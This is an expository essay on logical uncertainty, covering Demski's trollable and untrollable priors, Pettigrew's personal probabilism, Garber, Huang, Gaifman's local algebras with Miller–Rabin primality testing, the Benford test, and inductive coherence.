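This is sensible because A has turned out to be a stronger claim than she thought. Demski gives the Banach–Tarski paradox as an example from real mathematics. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them as two balls of the original size, and people who learn this may come to doubt the axiom.

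### True proofs in a misleading order

Every sentence has many consequences that the reasoner hasn't recognised, and someone could show her those of A and keep quiet about those of not-A. Demski calls such a person a troll. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, he proves that a troll who shows her nothing but theorems of PA can bring her probability for a sentence as close to 0 or 1 as he likes. Demski's main version has her condition on "t is provable" when she sees a proof of t. The simpler version below, in which she conditions on t itself, is mostly Scott Garrabrant's. It makes three assumptions about her prior P:

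- A program can compute P to any precision.
- P is coherent over propositional logic.
- P gives every theorem of PA a positive probability. Without this, she could not condition on some theorems.

The proof depends on a lemma: *if P(x) is positive, some theorem t of PA has a probability below 1/2 given x.*

Suppose that every theorem had a probability of at least 2/3 given x. Then every sentence that PA refutes would have a probability of at most 1/3, because its negation is a theorem. A program could estimate the probability of any sentence given x to within 1/10, and answer "yes" if the estimate was above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It would say "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence. The argument about D and G, which showed that no program can decide a completion of PA, rules out this program too. So some theorem t₁ has a probability below 2/3 given x. By the same reasoning,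 some theorem t₂ has a probability below 2/3 given "x and t₁". The theorem "t₁ and t₂" then has a probability below 4/9 given x. (If "x and t₁" has probability 0, t₁ alone is enough.)

The troll now proves "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is. The cases where x is true survive only if t is also true, so x loses more than half its weight. The cases where x is false all survive, because "x implies t" is true whenever x is false. Hence

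new odds on x = P(x and t) / P(not-x) < 1/2 · P(x) / P(not-x).

Her new probabilities satisfy the same three assumptions, so the troll can repeat this. If x starts with probability 1/2, ten such proofs bring it below one in a thousand. To raise the probability of x instead, he looks for a theorem t that is improbable given not-x and proves "not-x implies t". He finds the theorems he needs by running the reasoner's own program. He goes through the theorems of PA, computing the probability of each given x, until one is definitely below 1/2. The lemma guarantees that this search ends.

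If PA neither proves nor refutes x, and the prior is non-dogmatic over the sentences consistent with PA, the probability of x never reaches 0 or 1, and the troll can push it up and down forever. Demski shows that he can do this without hiding any proofs from her, by inserting his own theorems between those of an ordinary theorem prover and using more halvings and doublings in each round.

The method also works on sentences that somebody will later prove or refute, where her beliefs may matter more than they do for sentences that nobody can settle. Before Cole published the factors of 2^67 − 1, a troll could have made such a reasoner almost certain that the number is prime by showing her only true statements.

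### Can the reasoner outsmart the troll?

A reasoner who predicts the troll's next theorem has little to learn from it, so good predictions might seem to protect her. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016), Demski argues that they do not. He considers a troll who doesn't search for damaging theorems at all, but takes the theorems t₁, t₂, t₃, … in a simple order and proves "x implies t₁", "x implies t₂" and so on. After n proofs, the odds on x are the original odds multiplied by

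P(t₁ and t₂ and … and tₙ, given x).

This number never rises as n grows. Suppose it approached a positive limit c. Once it fell below 1.5c, every further theorem would have a probability of at least c/1.5c = 2/3 given x and the theorems so far, which the lemma rules out. So the limit is 0, and the troll drives the probability of x down to 0. This holds even if the reasoner has far more computing power than the troll. Her confidence in each next theorem may grow, but not fast enough to keep her total loss small.

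The same calculation without x shows that P(t₁ and … and tₙ) also tends to 0. The reasoner is therefore certain that some theorem of PA is false before she sees any proofs, and she remains certain after seeing any finite number of them.

The troll's proofs have no effect on a reasoner who has already proved the same theorems in her own order. But Demski mainly worries that her own order may be a bad one. The troll stands for an internal theorem prover that happens to find proofs in a misleading order. When Demski wrote, he did not know of any order that would make her beliefs converge.

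### Eisenstat's prior

Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the reasoner was ignoring where her information came from. If someone takes ten balls from a ball pit at random and all of them are blue, the pit is probably mostly blue, but the ten balls are much weaker evidence about the rest if he was choosing blue ones on purpose. The reasoner should therefore condition on both the theorem and the fact that someone announced it to her. Sam Eisenstat found a prior for which this approach works, and Demski presented it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018).

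The prior draws sentences at random, as Demski's original one does, with a positive chance μ(φ) of drawing each sentence φ. But it discards a sentence only if truth tables show that it contradicts the sentences already kept, and it treats the kept sentences as a sequence of announcements S₁, S₂, S₃, …. The probability of ψ is still the chance that the process eventually keeps ψ. When the reasoner sees a proof of φ as her nth theorem, she conditions on "Sₙ is φ" instead of on φ. Her new probability for ψ is the chance that new draws, filtered for consistency with the announcements so far, eventually include ψ.

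Suppose, for the same A and B, that nearly all draws are A, not-A, B or not-B, with equal chances. After the announcement "A implies B", the next draw is A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 1/4. If it is B, A still has an even chance of being true. If it is not-A or not-B, A is false. So P(A) = 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, and a similar count gives P(B) = 5/8. Ordinary conditioning would have given 1/3 and 2/3.

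The difference grows as the troll adds more implications. The bounds on Demski's original prior carry over to this one, and they hold after any number of announcements, because the next draw may always be the sentence itself or its negation. As long as the announcements do not settle x by propositional logic,

μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not-x).

If μ(x) is 0.01, no sequence of proofs can lower the probability of x below 0.01 unless it refutes x. With ordinary conditioning, seven of the troll's implications would lower that probability from 1/2 to below 0.008.

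### Why her beliefs converge

These bounds would still allow x to move up and down between them forever. Eisenstat argued that it does not, and his argument, as tidied up by a commenter on Demski's post, goes as follows. Let the announcements be theorems of PA in any order, let ψ be a sentence they never settle, and let ε be any small positive number.

1. Choose a finite set Φ of sentences that includes ψ, and make it large enough that a draw falls outside it with a chance of less than ε · μ(ψ). This is possible because the chances μ add up to 1.
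2. Consider the draws that follow some announcement, including any that the reasoner would discard. The chance that a sentence outside Φ comes up before ψ does is less than ε. Otherwise, the announcements and the draws from Φ alone determine whether she keeps ψ.
3. If Φ has k sentences, there are at most 2ᵏ combinations of truth values for them. An announcement may rule out some of these combinations, and they never come back. So after some announcement N, no more of them disappear.
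4. After N, the same draws from Φ always lead to the same decision about ψ. The reasoner's probabilities for ψ at any two later times therefore differ by less than ε.

The argument works for every ε, so her probability for ψ converges. The order of the proofs does not affect the limit, because the same combinations are eventually eliminated in any order. If every theorem of PA eventually arrives, only the combinations consistent with PA remain. The limit is then Demski's original prior over PA, with μ as the chance of drawing each sentence, and it is coherent over PA. Like every limit-computable coherent assignment, it leaves the reasoner in serious doubt about some true Π1 sentence.

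A troll can still cause large swings, but only a limited number of them, because combinations can disappear at most 2ᵏ − 1 times and the probability of ψ moves by less than ε between these times.

### What the repair costs

A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version of the result, objects that the bounds protect few sentences. Since the chances μ add up to 1, at most a hundred sentences can have a chance of 0.01 or more. A troll may be able to move the reasoner's probability for any other sentence from below 0.01 to above 0.99 before that probability settles. The objection seems right for anyone who has to act on the reasoner's beliefs before they converge.

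The bounds also limit what the reasoner can learn from honest evidence. If the announcements never settle x, its probability can't rise above 1 − μ(not-x), so she cannot learn that PA is consistent from any number of theorems of PA. Another commenter calls the escape from the troll "a bit cheaty" because the reasoner expects the next announcements to be random draws from the same μ, however one-sided the earlier ones have been. She never concludes that someone is selecting them. Demski later called the prior "dumb" because its user doesn't look for hidden rules behind what she observes and assumes that if there is a law, somebody will eventually announce it.

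In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Demski sketches an argument that a computable prior cannot account much better for the source of its information. He imagines a listener who hears a speaker make one claim after another. The listener's probabilities are computable, and those for a sentence and its negation never add to more than 1. She trusts the speaker, so her probability for a sentence is 1 given that he claims it. For every program that lists sentences, she gives positive probability to his following it.

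One such program lists the theorems of PA. If the speaker follows it for long enough, her probability that he will keep following it rises above 2/3. She must then give every theorem of PA a probability above 2/3, including those he has not reached, and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/3. Her probabilities would then let a program separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. Eisenstat's prior avoids the contradiction by giving probability 0 to the event that the speaker lists all the theorems of PA.

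A commenter asked why the listener could not expect the speaker to follow this program and still be wrong about which theorems it will print. Demski replied that probability theory rules this out. If a hypothesis implies that the speaker will claim t at step one million, the listener must consider that event at least as probable as the hypothesis, even if working out the implication would take her years. Another commenter attributed the problem to the assumption that the speaker will always be honest, and suggested trusting only what he says within the next thousand steps or so. Demski agreed that this could be tractable, but found it unsatisfying that such a listener could not even consider that the speaker might be perfectly honest.

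In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018), Appel tried to let the reasoner learn some rules. His process draws random programs as well as sentences. Each program is a constraint that accepts or rejects a list of sentences within a known time. The process drops programs that reject the theorems announced so far, and the remaining programs influence which sentence comes next. A reasoner could then come to trust a source that has been reliable, without predicting everything it will ever print. Appel offers only informal arguments that the method works, and he found a problem with it. A constraint may at some point reject both a sentence and its negation, and the reasoner then becomes nearly certain that a rule which has always held will eventually fail.

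Demski also came to doubt that the update has to be Bayesian. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he points out that an agent's future self may respond to a proof with computations too complicated for its present self to predict. The present self might therefore approve of a good updating method other than conditioning. Logical inductors use such a method, and their beliefs also converge.

Appel also objects that even propositional consistency is too strong a requirement. A formula with thousands of "and"s, "or"s and "not"s may be a contradiction that no existing computer could detect in a reasonable time. Eisenstat's reasoner gives every such contradiction probability 0 from the start, so she is never unsure about a kind of puzzle that people find hard.

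## How can a limited reasoner be unsure of something provable?

A first-year logic student who has just learned the method of truth tables must work out whether Peirce's law, "if ((if p then q) then p), then p", is always true. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, uses this case against theories on which she should be certain immediately. Her table has four rows, one for each combination of truth values for p and q, and it seems reasonable for her to become more confident each time she finds the law true in a row. If she gives the law an independent 80 per cent chance of being true in each row, her probability that it is always true starts at 0.8⁴, or 0.41, and rises through 0.51, 0.64 and 0.80 to 1. Eisenstat's reasoner, who is unsure of most theorems of PA, would give the law probability 1 before filling in any rows. Since the 1960s, philosophers have looked for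 rules that let the student be unsure without letting her believe whatever she likes.

### Hacking's personal possibilities

A Dutch book guarantees a loss in every possible case, so whether a set of bets is a Dutch book depends on which cases count as possible. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed counting every case that the reasoner has not ruled out, even if it contains a hidden contradiction. He called this personal possibility.

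The earlier reasoner loses at least 10 cents to the bookie because she prices φ at 70 cents and ψ at 60, although φ implies ψ. If she has not discovered the implication, she still has to consider the case in which φ is true and ψ is false. There, the φ ticket she bought pays $1 and she owes nothing on the ψ ticket she sold, which leaves her 90 cents ahead, so as far as she can tell, the bets do not guarantee a loss.

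Pettigrew extends this to a second argument for coherence, which concerns accuracy instead of money. It calls a reasoner's probabilities irrational if some alternative would be closer to the truth in every possible case. One way to measure the error is to take the distance of each probability from the truth value, 1 or 0, and add up the squares. Here is what happens if she replaces 0.7 and 0.6 with 0.65 for both sentences:

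| | Error of 0.7 and 0.6 | Error of 0.65 and 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| Only ψ true | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| Neither true | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| Only φ true | 0.450 | 0.545 |

The change is an improvement in the first three cases but not in the last, so only someone who has ruled out the last case can be sure that it is an improvement.

Both arguments lead to the same rule, which Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism. The reasoner's probabilities must be a weighted average of the truth values in the worlds that are personally possible for her. A coherent assignment over PA is also a weighted average of truth values, but it is taken over completions of PA, whereas some personally possible worlds may be impossible.

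Suppose she has opinions about only three sentences, A, B and C, and C is "A or B" written in a form she doesn't recognise. She can't yet rule out any of the eight combinations of truth values, so the rule allows any probabilities, even 0.9 for A and 0.1 for C. Once she recognises that C is "A or B", only four combinations remain, so P(C) must be at least as high as P(A) and P(B), and no higher than their sum. If she then discovers that A and B are not both true, P(C) must equal P(A) + P(B). Each of the usual rules of coherence applies to her only once she has done the reasoning behind it.

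The main difficulty is that the rule demands little of someone who has not yet done any reasoning. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci objects that the rule is empty, because for any proposition there could be somebody for whom it might still be false. Pettigrew replies that Dogramaci has shown only that there is no proposition the rule requires everyone to be certain of. A logic teacher who has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not-q then not-p" must still be certain of it, and he violates the rule if a lapse leaves him only 50 per cent confident.

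Another objection is that a sentence could be true in all the student's personally possible worlds without her noticing. Pettigrew answers that she cannot rule out every world in which a sentence is false without realising that she has. But suppose she checks the four rows of her table on four different days and never notices that there are no other rows. We can still excuse her doubt by saying that a world with a fifth row remains possible for her. If we can always add such a world, no one can ever break the rule.

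### Garber's sentences about implication

In 1983 Daniel Garber proposed giving the reasoner explicit opinions about what implies what, in order to solve the problem of old evidence. Long before Einstein completed his theory of gravity, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein became more confident in his theory when he found that it accounted for the discrepancy. But if H is the theory and E is the known motion of Mercury, then P(E) = 1 and P(H given E) = P(H), so E cannot confirm H. Garber answered that Einstein gained confidence by learning that H implies E.

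Garber adds "H implies E" to the language as a new atomic sentence, meaning one that propositional logic treats as a single unit. Truth tables cannot settle it, so it can have a probability between 0 and 1. One rule ties it to its meaning: the case in which H and "H implies E" are true but E is false gets probability 0. When E is certain, four cases remain, to which the reasoner might give these weights:

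| | "H implies E" is true | "H implies E" is false |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| H is false | 0.1 | 0.4 |

At first P(H) is 0.5. When she learns that H implies E, she keeps only the first column, and P(H) rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. As Pettigrew points out, this would not work without the additional sentence. Someone with opinions about only H and E could at most rule out the case where H is true and E is false, which already has probability 0.

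Garber's rule permits this increase but does not require it. If the weights in the table had been 0.2 and 0.3 in the first row and 0.3 and 0.2 in the second, the same discovery would have lowered P(H) from 0.5 to 0.4. The rule also barely constrains beliefs about implication. A reasoner can obey it while being certain that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A does not imply C. Nor is she a model for the student, because she remains coherent over propositional logic and so gives Peirce's law probability 1 from the start.

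### Learning without a sentence for what one has learned

Garber's reasoner conditions on a sentence that she already has an opinion about. Pettigrew argues that some logical learning does not work this way. A person might have a probability for "H implies E" before she understands how it is connected with H and E. Once she understands, she rules out the case in which H and "H implies E" are true and E is false, but conditioning on any one of her three sentences would not rule out exactly that case. Adding a sentence that describes the case would not help, because she would first have to learn what that sentence meant.

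Under superconditioning, Pettigrew's rule for such cases, she expresses her probabilities as weights on the personally possible worlds, deletes the worlds she has ruled out, and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. In his example, she knows that C is "A or B", and her probabilities for A, B and C are 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4. Only one set of weights gives these values: 2/12 for both A and B, 1/12 for only A, 6/12 for only B, and 3/12 for neither. If she learns from a truth table that A and B are not both true, she deletes the first weight and rescales the rest, so her probabilities become 1/10, 6/10 and 7/10. Versions of the betting and accuracy arguments that cover beliefs at two times show that she should plan to update this way.

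Sometimes more than one set of weights fits her probabilities, and the rule then leaves her a great deal of freedom. Suppose she has the same three probabilities but has not yet recognised C as "A or B". If she had already put all her weight on the worlds where C and "A or B" agree, recognising C leaves P(A) at 1/4. If she had treated the three sentences as independent, P(A) rises to 3/10. If she had thought C false exactly when A was true, P(A) falls to 0. Her original probabilities fit all three sets of weights, so superconditioning permits all three results.

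### A tree of possibilities, some of them impossible

Pettigrew doesn't specify which worlds a reasoner starts with. *On Learning to Prove* (Huang, 2019) builds a list of worlds from the work of the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. It uses a language with finitely many predicates and no function symbols, and sorts sentences by depth, the largest number of quantifiers nested inside one another. Each depth has finitely many possibilities, which are mutually exclusive and together cover every case.

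In Huang's example the only predicate is "less than", with no assumption that it behaves as it does for numbers. A possibility of depth 2 states which kinds of object exist. We can count the kinds as follows:

1. An object is either less than itself or not, which gives 2 options.
2. A second object can be related to it in 2³ = 8 ways, depending on whether the first is less than the second, the second is less than the first, and the second is less than itself.
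3. For each of these 8 ways, there either is or isn't such a second object, which gives 2⁸ = 256 options.
4. So there are 2 × 256 = 512 kinds of object. Each kind either exists or doesn't, which gives 2⁵¹² possibilities, or about 10¹⁵⁴.

A sentence of depth 2, such as "for every object there is a smaller one", is true in some of these possibilities and false in the rest. The reasoner divides a weight of 1 among the possibilities, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the possibilities where it is true. At depth 3, each possibility splits into more detailed ones that divide its weight, so the possibilities form a tree.

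Many of the possibilities are contradictory. In one, for example, every object is less than itself, yet each must be accompanied by an object that is not less than itself. Simple tests detect some contradictions, but others appear only in the more detailed possibilities further down the tree, and no program can calculate how far down one has to look. Until a contradiction appears, the reasoner may give weight to the possibility containing it, so equivalent sentences can have different probabilities. Suppose sentences X and Y describe two different contradictory possibilities, each with positive weight. "X" and "X and Y" are logically equivalent, because neither can be true. But no possibility on the list makes both X and Y true, so "X and Y" has probability 0 while X has a positive probability.

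Some of the familiar rules still hold. P(not-φ) is 1 − P(φ), "φ and ψ" is never more probable than φ, and "φ or ψ" is never less probable. Huang's reasoner is uncertain about quantifiers but not about truth tables. If p and q are sentences of the same depth, Peirce's law is true in every possibility, so she too gives it probability 1.

In Huang's *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (2020), when the reasoner refutes a possibility, its weight passes to its nearest surviving relatives on the tree. Suppose U has weight 0.5, divided into U₁ with 0.2 and U₂ with 0.3, and another branch V has the other 0.5. If she refutes U₁, U₂ rises to 0.5 and V is unchanged. Ordinary conditioning would rescale both U₂ and V, to 0.375 and 0.625. Huang calls the procedure a form of Bayesian update, but it follows Bayes' rule only within the part of the tree where the refutation occurs. Huang compares plausibility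 with energy, in that deduction moves it from place to place while the total stays fixed.

Huang proves that her probabilities converge to a coherent assignment over pure logic if she starts with positive weight on every possibility that the simple tests do not refute, and removes contradictory ones as more detailed descriptions expose them. Since the weight of a consistent possibility never falls, the limit gives every consistent sentence a positive probability, and by Church's theorem no program can compute the limit. Huang wanted to use the tree as a basis for a theorem prover that would learn by playing games against itself, but he presents the idea as a thought experiment because even two nested quantifiers and one predicate require far more weights than any computer could store.

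### Why a limit on proof length is not enough

A simpler way to model a limited reasoner would be to limit the length of the proofs she has to respect. Suppose she must obey the rules of coherence only when the relevant proof has at most a thousand lines. It might seem that she could then be unsure of a theorem whose shortest proof has a million lines. But short proofs can be chained together:

1. The first line of the long proof is an axiom, so it has probability 1.
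2. Suppose that α and β are earlier lines and have probability 1. Then not-α and not-β have probability 0, so "not-α or not-β" has probability 0 as well, and "α and β" has probability 1.
3. If the next line γ follows from α and β in one step, "α and β" implies γ by a short proof. So γ has probability 1.
4. The same reasoning applies to every later line, including the theorem at the end.

Lowering the limit from a thousand lines to ten would make little difference, since each link in the chain needs only a few.

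In 2004 Gaifman proposed limiting the sentences instead of the number of steps. The reasoner considers a finite set of sentences, and a proof counts only if all its lines are in that set. The rules of coherence apply only to the sentences in the set and what can be proved inside it. Gaifman calls this structure a local algebra. If we join two such proofs, every line of the combined proof is also in the set, so chaining never adds a requirement that the rules did not already include. The million-line proof no longer forces her to be certain, because she has no probabilities for most of its lines. Since the set is finite, a program can find everything provable in it by applying the rules of proof until nothing new appears.

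For example, someone may know that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 91 and wonder whether it is prime. If no sentence in her set mentions 7 or 13, she can give "91 is prime" a probability of 1/2. Once she adds "7 × 13 = 91", the steps of the multiplication, and "if 7 × 13 = 91, then 91 is not prime", the probability must be 0. Similarly, the student can be unsure of Peirce's law as long as her set does not include the sentences from which she could prove it.

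Gaifman's rules leave the choice of set to the context. The same sentence can have probability 1/2 relative to one set and 0 relative to a larger one, and coherence within each set does not determine how to get from the old probabilities to the new ones. The proposal also treats considering the lines of a proof as the same as seeing how they fit together. If someone is given all the lines of a difficult proof in random order and considers each one, her set contains the whole proof. The rules then require her to be certain of the theorem, even though putting the lines in order might take her weeks.

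### How probable is it that a number is prime after it has passed a test?

Gaifman's main example is random testing for primes, which computers carry out routinely. The standard test comes from Gary Miller and Michael Rabin. It is simplest for an odd number n where (n − 1)/2 is also odd, such as 91. The test picks a random number a from 1 to n − 1, raises it to the power (n − 1)/2, and divides the result by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always 1 or n − 1, so any other remainder proves that n is composite. For 91, the power is 45. If a is 2, the remainder is 57, which shows that 91 is composite. If a is 9, the remainder is 1, and the test fails to show this. Of the 90 possible choices of a, 18 give a remainder of 1 or 90, so the test has a 1/5 chance of missing that 91 is composite. Other odd numbers need a slightly longer procedure, and the chance of missing a composite number is never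 more than 1/4.

Suppose that n passes ten independent tests. If n is composite, the chance of this was at most 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million. The chance that a number that has passed is composite is a different probability, because it also depends on how common primes were among the numbers tested.

Let the prior probability that n is prime be at least 1/1,000. By the prime number theorem, this is a reasonable assumption for a number of up to 434 digits about which one knows nothing else. The odds that n is composite are then at most 999 to 1. A prime always passes, so by Bayes' theorem ten passed tests multiply these odds by at most 4⁻¹⁰:

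odds that n is composite ≤ 999 × 4⁻¹⁰ < 2¹⁰ × 2⁻²⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰.

A probability is never larger than the corresponding odds, so n is prime with a probability above 1 − 2⁻¹⁰. Fifty tests give 999 × 4⁻⁵⁰ < 2¹⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a probability above 1 − 2⁻⁹⁰. The effect of the prior is easy to see after ten tests:

| Prior probability that n is prime | Highest probability that n is composite after ten passed tests |
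|---|---|
| 1/2 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1/1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1/1,000,000 | about 49 in 100 |

So 4⁻¹⁰ is close to the right bound only for someone who started at even odds. After fifty tests, the difference between these priors hardly matters in practice, because even the last one gives a probability below 10⁻²⁴ that n is composite.

A fully coherent reasoner could not use this calculation, because her prior would already be 1 or 0. It requires someone who is unsure of a provable sentence but reasons correctly about the tests, which Gaifman's local algebras allow. Her set of sentences contains "n is prime", "n passes with this choice of a" and "if n is prime, it passes", but none of the long calculations that would settle whether n is prime.

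### Is it a fault to stop calculating?

Gaifman sees no difference in principle between the effort of computing and the effort of doing an experiment. Suppose an engineer wants to know how many of a million bolts are defective. She could test every bolt, but she tests a sample and settles for a probability. Similarly, a mathematician who wants to know whether n is prime could run a calculation that is sure to give the answer, but runs fifty random tests instead. Both could reach certainty with more work, but it is sensible not to do that work. Gaifman argues that if the engineer's uncertainty is rational, so is the mathematician's.

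The philosopher Isaac Levi took the opposite view. He distinguished between what people are committed to believing and how well they fulfill that commitment. On his account, anyone who accepts the axioms of PA is committed to believing all their consequences. If the mathematician fails to believe one of them, she may have a good excuse, but she has still failed to meet her commitment. She can remedy this with training in logic or a computer. The engineer has broken no such commitment, because nothing she believes settles how many bolts are defective. Levi thought a theory of rational probability should describe the mathematician's commitments and leave out her limits, which are defects for her to correct.

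Levi is right that the two cases differ, since the mathematician's own axioms fix the answer and the engineer's beliefs do not. But the mathematician has to decide whether to rely on n now, before she can work out the answer, and a commitment she cannot yet fulfil gives her no probability to use. Training and computers also take time and money, so even someone who accepts Levi's view has to decide how much of this remedy is worthwhile.

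Pettigrew offers a way of making that decision, which Hacking had already suggested. It uses I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that a reasoner should never expect free information to make her decisions worse. If the information isn't free, she should get it when she expects to gain more from it than she gives up. Suppose the student gives Peirce's law a probability of 0.9, and someone offers her a bet that pays her $10 if the law is always true and costs her $50 if it isn't. If she accepts without checking, her expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = $4. If she fills in the truth table first, she will accept only if the law holds, and her expected gain is 0.9 × 10 = $9. The table is therefore worth up to $5 to her. If she values the time and effort of filling in its four rows at less than $5, she is irrational not to do it.

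On this account, the same doubt can be irrational in one person and reasonable in another. Pettigrew would be at fault for doubting De Morgan's laws, which he has derived a hundred times, because checking them would take him almost no effort, but a beginner might not be. An ideal reasoner for whom deduction took no effort would have to be logically omniscient, but might still leave bolts untested, because testing them would still take effort. Pettigrew thus concludes that ideal rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about the world, a view the philosopher Declan Smithies had defended on other grounds. Like Gaifman, Pettigrew argues from the effort involved, not from Levi's commitments.

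Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper object that Hacking's approach does not describe what people with limited minds can infer. Pettigrew accepts that he has no account of how a piece of reasoning rules out a world, and suggests that Bjerring and Skipper's model of reasoning could supply one.

Another difficulty is that the value of checking depends on the probabilities in question. If the student had started by giving Peirce's law a probability of 0.999, the truth table would have been worth only 5 cents to her, and she could reasonably have skipped it. Hacking's rule allows her to start with either 0.999 or 0.9 before she has examined the formula.

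## How can a procedure predict results before they are proved?

Hacking's rule does not tell the student which probability to start with. For many mathematical questions, the student can estimate one from similar questions with known answers. If a sentence belongs to a class in which a quarter of the settled cases are true, 0.25 is a sensible probability until someone works out the answer. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, point out that probabilities can converge to a coherent assignment without such reasoning. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives a practical case. Someone choosing between the sorting methods quicksort and mergesort knows that quicksort is usually faster. She could run both on her data to see which is faster this time, but then she would no longer need a prediction.

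### The Benford test

One fast-growing sequence begins with 3³ = 27. The second number is 3 to the power 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of powers, 3 to the power 3 to the power 3, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in all. Each number comes from an operation that repeats the previous operation, as taking powers repeats multiplication. The nth number is usually written 3↑ⁿ3.

All these numbers are powers of 3. The proportion of powers of 3 that begin with the digit 1 tends to log₁₀(2), about 0.30103. Six of the first twenty begin with 1, from 19,683 to 1,162,261,467. A number begins with 1 exactly when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below log₁₀(2), and the fractional parts for the powers of 3 spread evenly between 0 and 1. Benford's law says that first digits follow the same pattern in many naturally occurring collections of numbers.

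The first two numbers in the sequence 3↑ⁿ3 begin with 2 and 7. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of the third. They propose a test for procedures that must answer within a time limit. The probability that a procedure assigns to the sentence "3↑ⁿ3 begins with 1" should tend to 0.30103 as n grows. Each of these sentences gets a single probability, and the limit is taken over the sentences rather than over successive estimates for one of them. The time allowed may grow very fast with a sentence's position on the list of all sentences, but the numbers in the sequence grow faster still.

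The target of 0.30103 depends on two unproved assumptions: that first digits in this thinned-out sequence of powers occur with the same frequency as in the powers of 3 in general, and that no fast method can predict them any better. Any other fast-growing sequence with these properties would also work.

A program could pass the test by printing 0.30103 whenever it recognised a question of this form. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore ask for the right answer on every "irreducible pattern". This is an infinite class of provable or refutable sentences that a fast program can recognise, and whose truth values look like tosses of a coin that lands "true" with probability p. The class must pass a check for every fast program W that selects some of its members. Among the first m sentences that W selects, the proportion of true ones has to lie within

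c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m

of p, where k(W) is the length of W in bits and c is a constant for the whole class. A class in which every second sentence is true fails, because a short program can select only the true ones.

The square roots come from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the average of m coin tosses differs from its expected value. Apart from c and k(W), the allowance is about 0.015 for ten thousand sentences and 0.0016 for a million. Longer programs get a larger allowance because there are so many of them that some will select an unusual run by chance. If real coin tosses decided the truth values, the class would pass every check with probability 1.

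### Choosing a reference class

To predict a sentence, the 2015 algorithm looks for a class of similar sentences whose frequency it can use. The difficulty is that every sentence belongs to many classes. "3↑⁵3 begins with 1" is a claim about this sequence, a claim about a power of 3, and a claim about a first digit, and the frequencies in these classes may differ. We can picture the algorithm as judging a dispute between a critic and a defender over a proposed probability P:

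1. The critic names a class Y that contains the sentence.
2. The defender names a class X that also contains it.
3. They go through the sentences that belong to both classes, in order, and stop at the first one that a search for proofs cannot settle in the time allowed. Let Q be the number of settled sentences and F the proportion of them that are true.
4. The penalty for P is the length of X in bits or the misfit, whichever is larger. The misfit is |F − P| · √Q, divided by the length of Y in bits and by √(log log Q).

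The critic tries to raise the penalty and the defender tries to lower it. The algorithm tries all the short programs that could define X and Y, and outputs the P with the lowest penalty when both choose as well as they can.

Suppose the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern S with probability p. If P is close to p, the defender can answer any Y the critic names by naming S. The sentences in both S and Y are a selection from S, so the proportion of true ones stays near p, and the penalty stays below a fixed bound. If P is too far from p, the critic names S. Whichever short X the defender chooses, the proportion of true sentences among those in both S and X is again near p, so the misfit grows as more sentences are settled. A long X does not help, because its length adds to the penalty. The penalty for a wrong P therefore eventually exceeds the bound, and the algorithm's answers tend to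 p.

This can take a very long time. Suppose the program for S has 100 bits and the true frequency is 0.301. The defender of the right answer may incur a penalty of 100 for naming S. When the critic names S against P = 0.5, the misfit does not pass 100 until about eight billion sentences are settled. For first digits of 3↑ⁿ3, two sentences are settled, both false. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the run-time is not practical and present the algorithm as proof that the property is achievable.

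They say the algorithm's main drawback is that it is not designed to satisfy the rules of probability. The 2015 paper illustrates this with the list ψ, not-not-ψ, not-not-not-not-ψ and so on. If ψ is provable, the algorithm's probabilities along the list tend to 1, and if ψ is refutable, they tend to 0. If the axioms neither prove nor refute ψ, it is unclear whether the probabilities converge. The paper leaves open whether any procedure can pass the general test and also converge, along such lists, to a coherent assignment.

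### Keeping up with logical relations

*Inductive Coherence* addresses the other half of the problem. Suppose a program f, on each input, prints 0, prints 1 or runs forever. The sentences "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" cannot both be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1 even before anyone runs f on n, but coherence in the limit does not ensure this.

The proposed remedy is to look at the nth sentence on a list at the nth stage of the estimates. The lists must be quick to write, meaning that some program prints the nth sentence within a time bounded by a fixed power of n, but the proofs can be as long as they like. Let Pₙ be the estimates at stage n. They are inductively coherent over PA if they meet three conditions for all such lists:

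- Pₙ(0 = 1) tends to 0.
- If PA proves that each φₙ implies φₙ₊₁, then Pₙ(φₙ) converges.
- If PA proves for each n that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Pₙ(φₙ) + Pₙ(ψₙ) + Pₙ(χₙ) tends to 1.

If every φₙ is a theorem, the third condition applies to the triple φₙ, "0 = 1", "0 = 1". The probability of "0 = 1" tends to 0, so Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, even if the shortest proof of φₙ is far too long to find by stage n. A list that repeats one sentence forever is also quick to write, so the conditions apply to such lists too, and this shows that the estimates converge to a coherent assignment.

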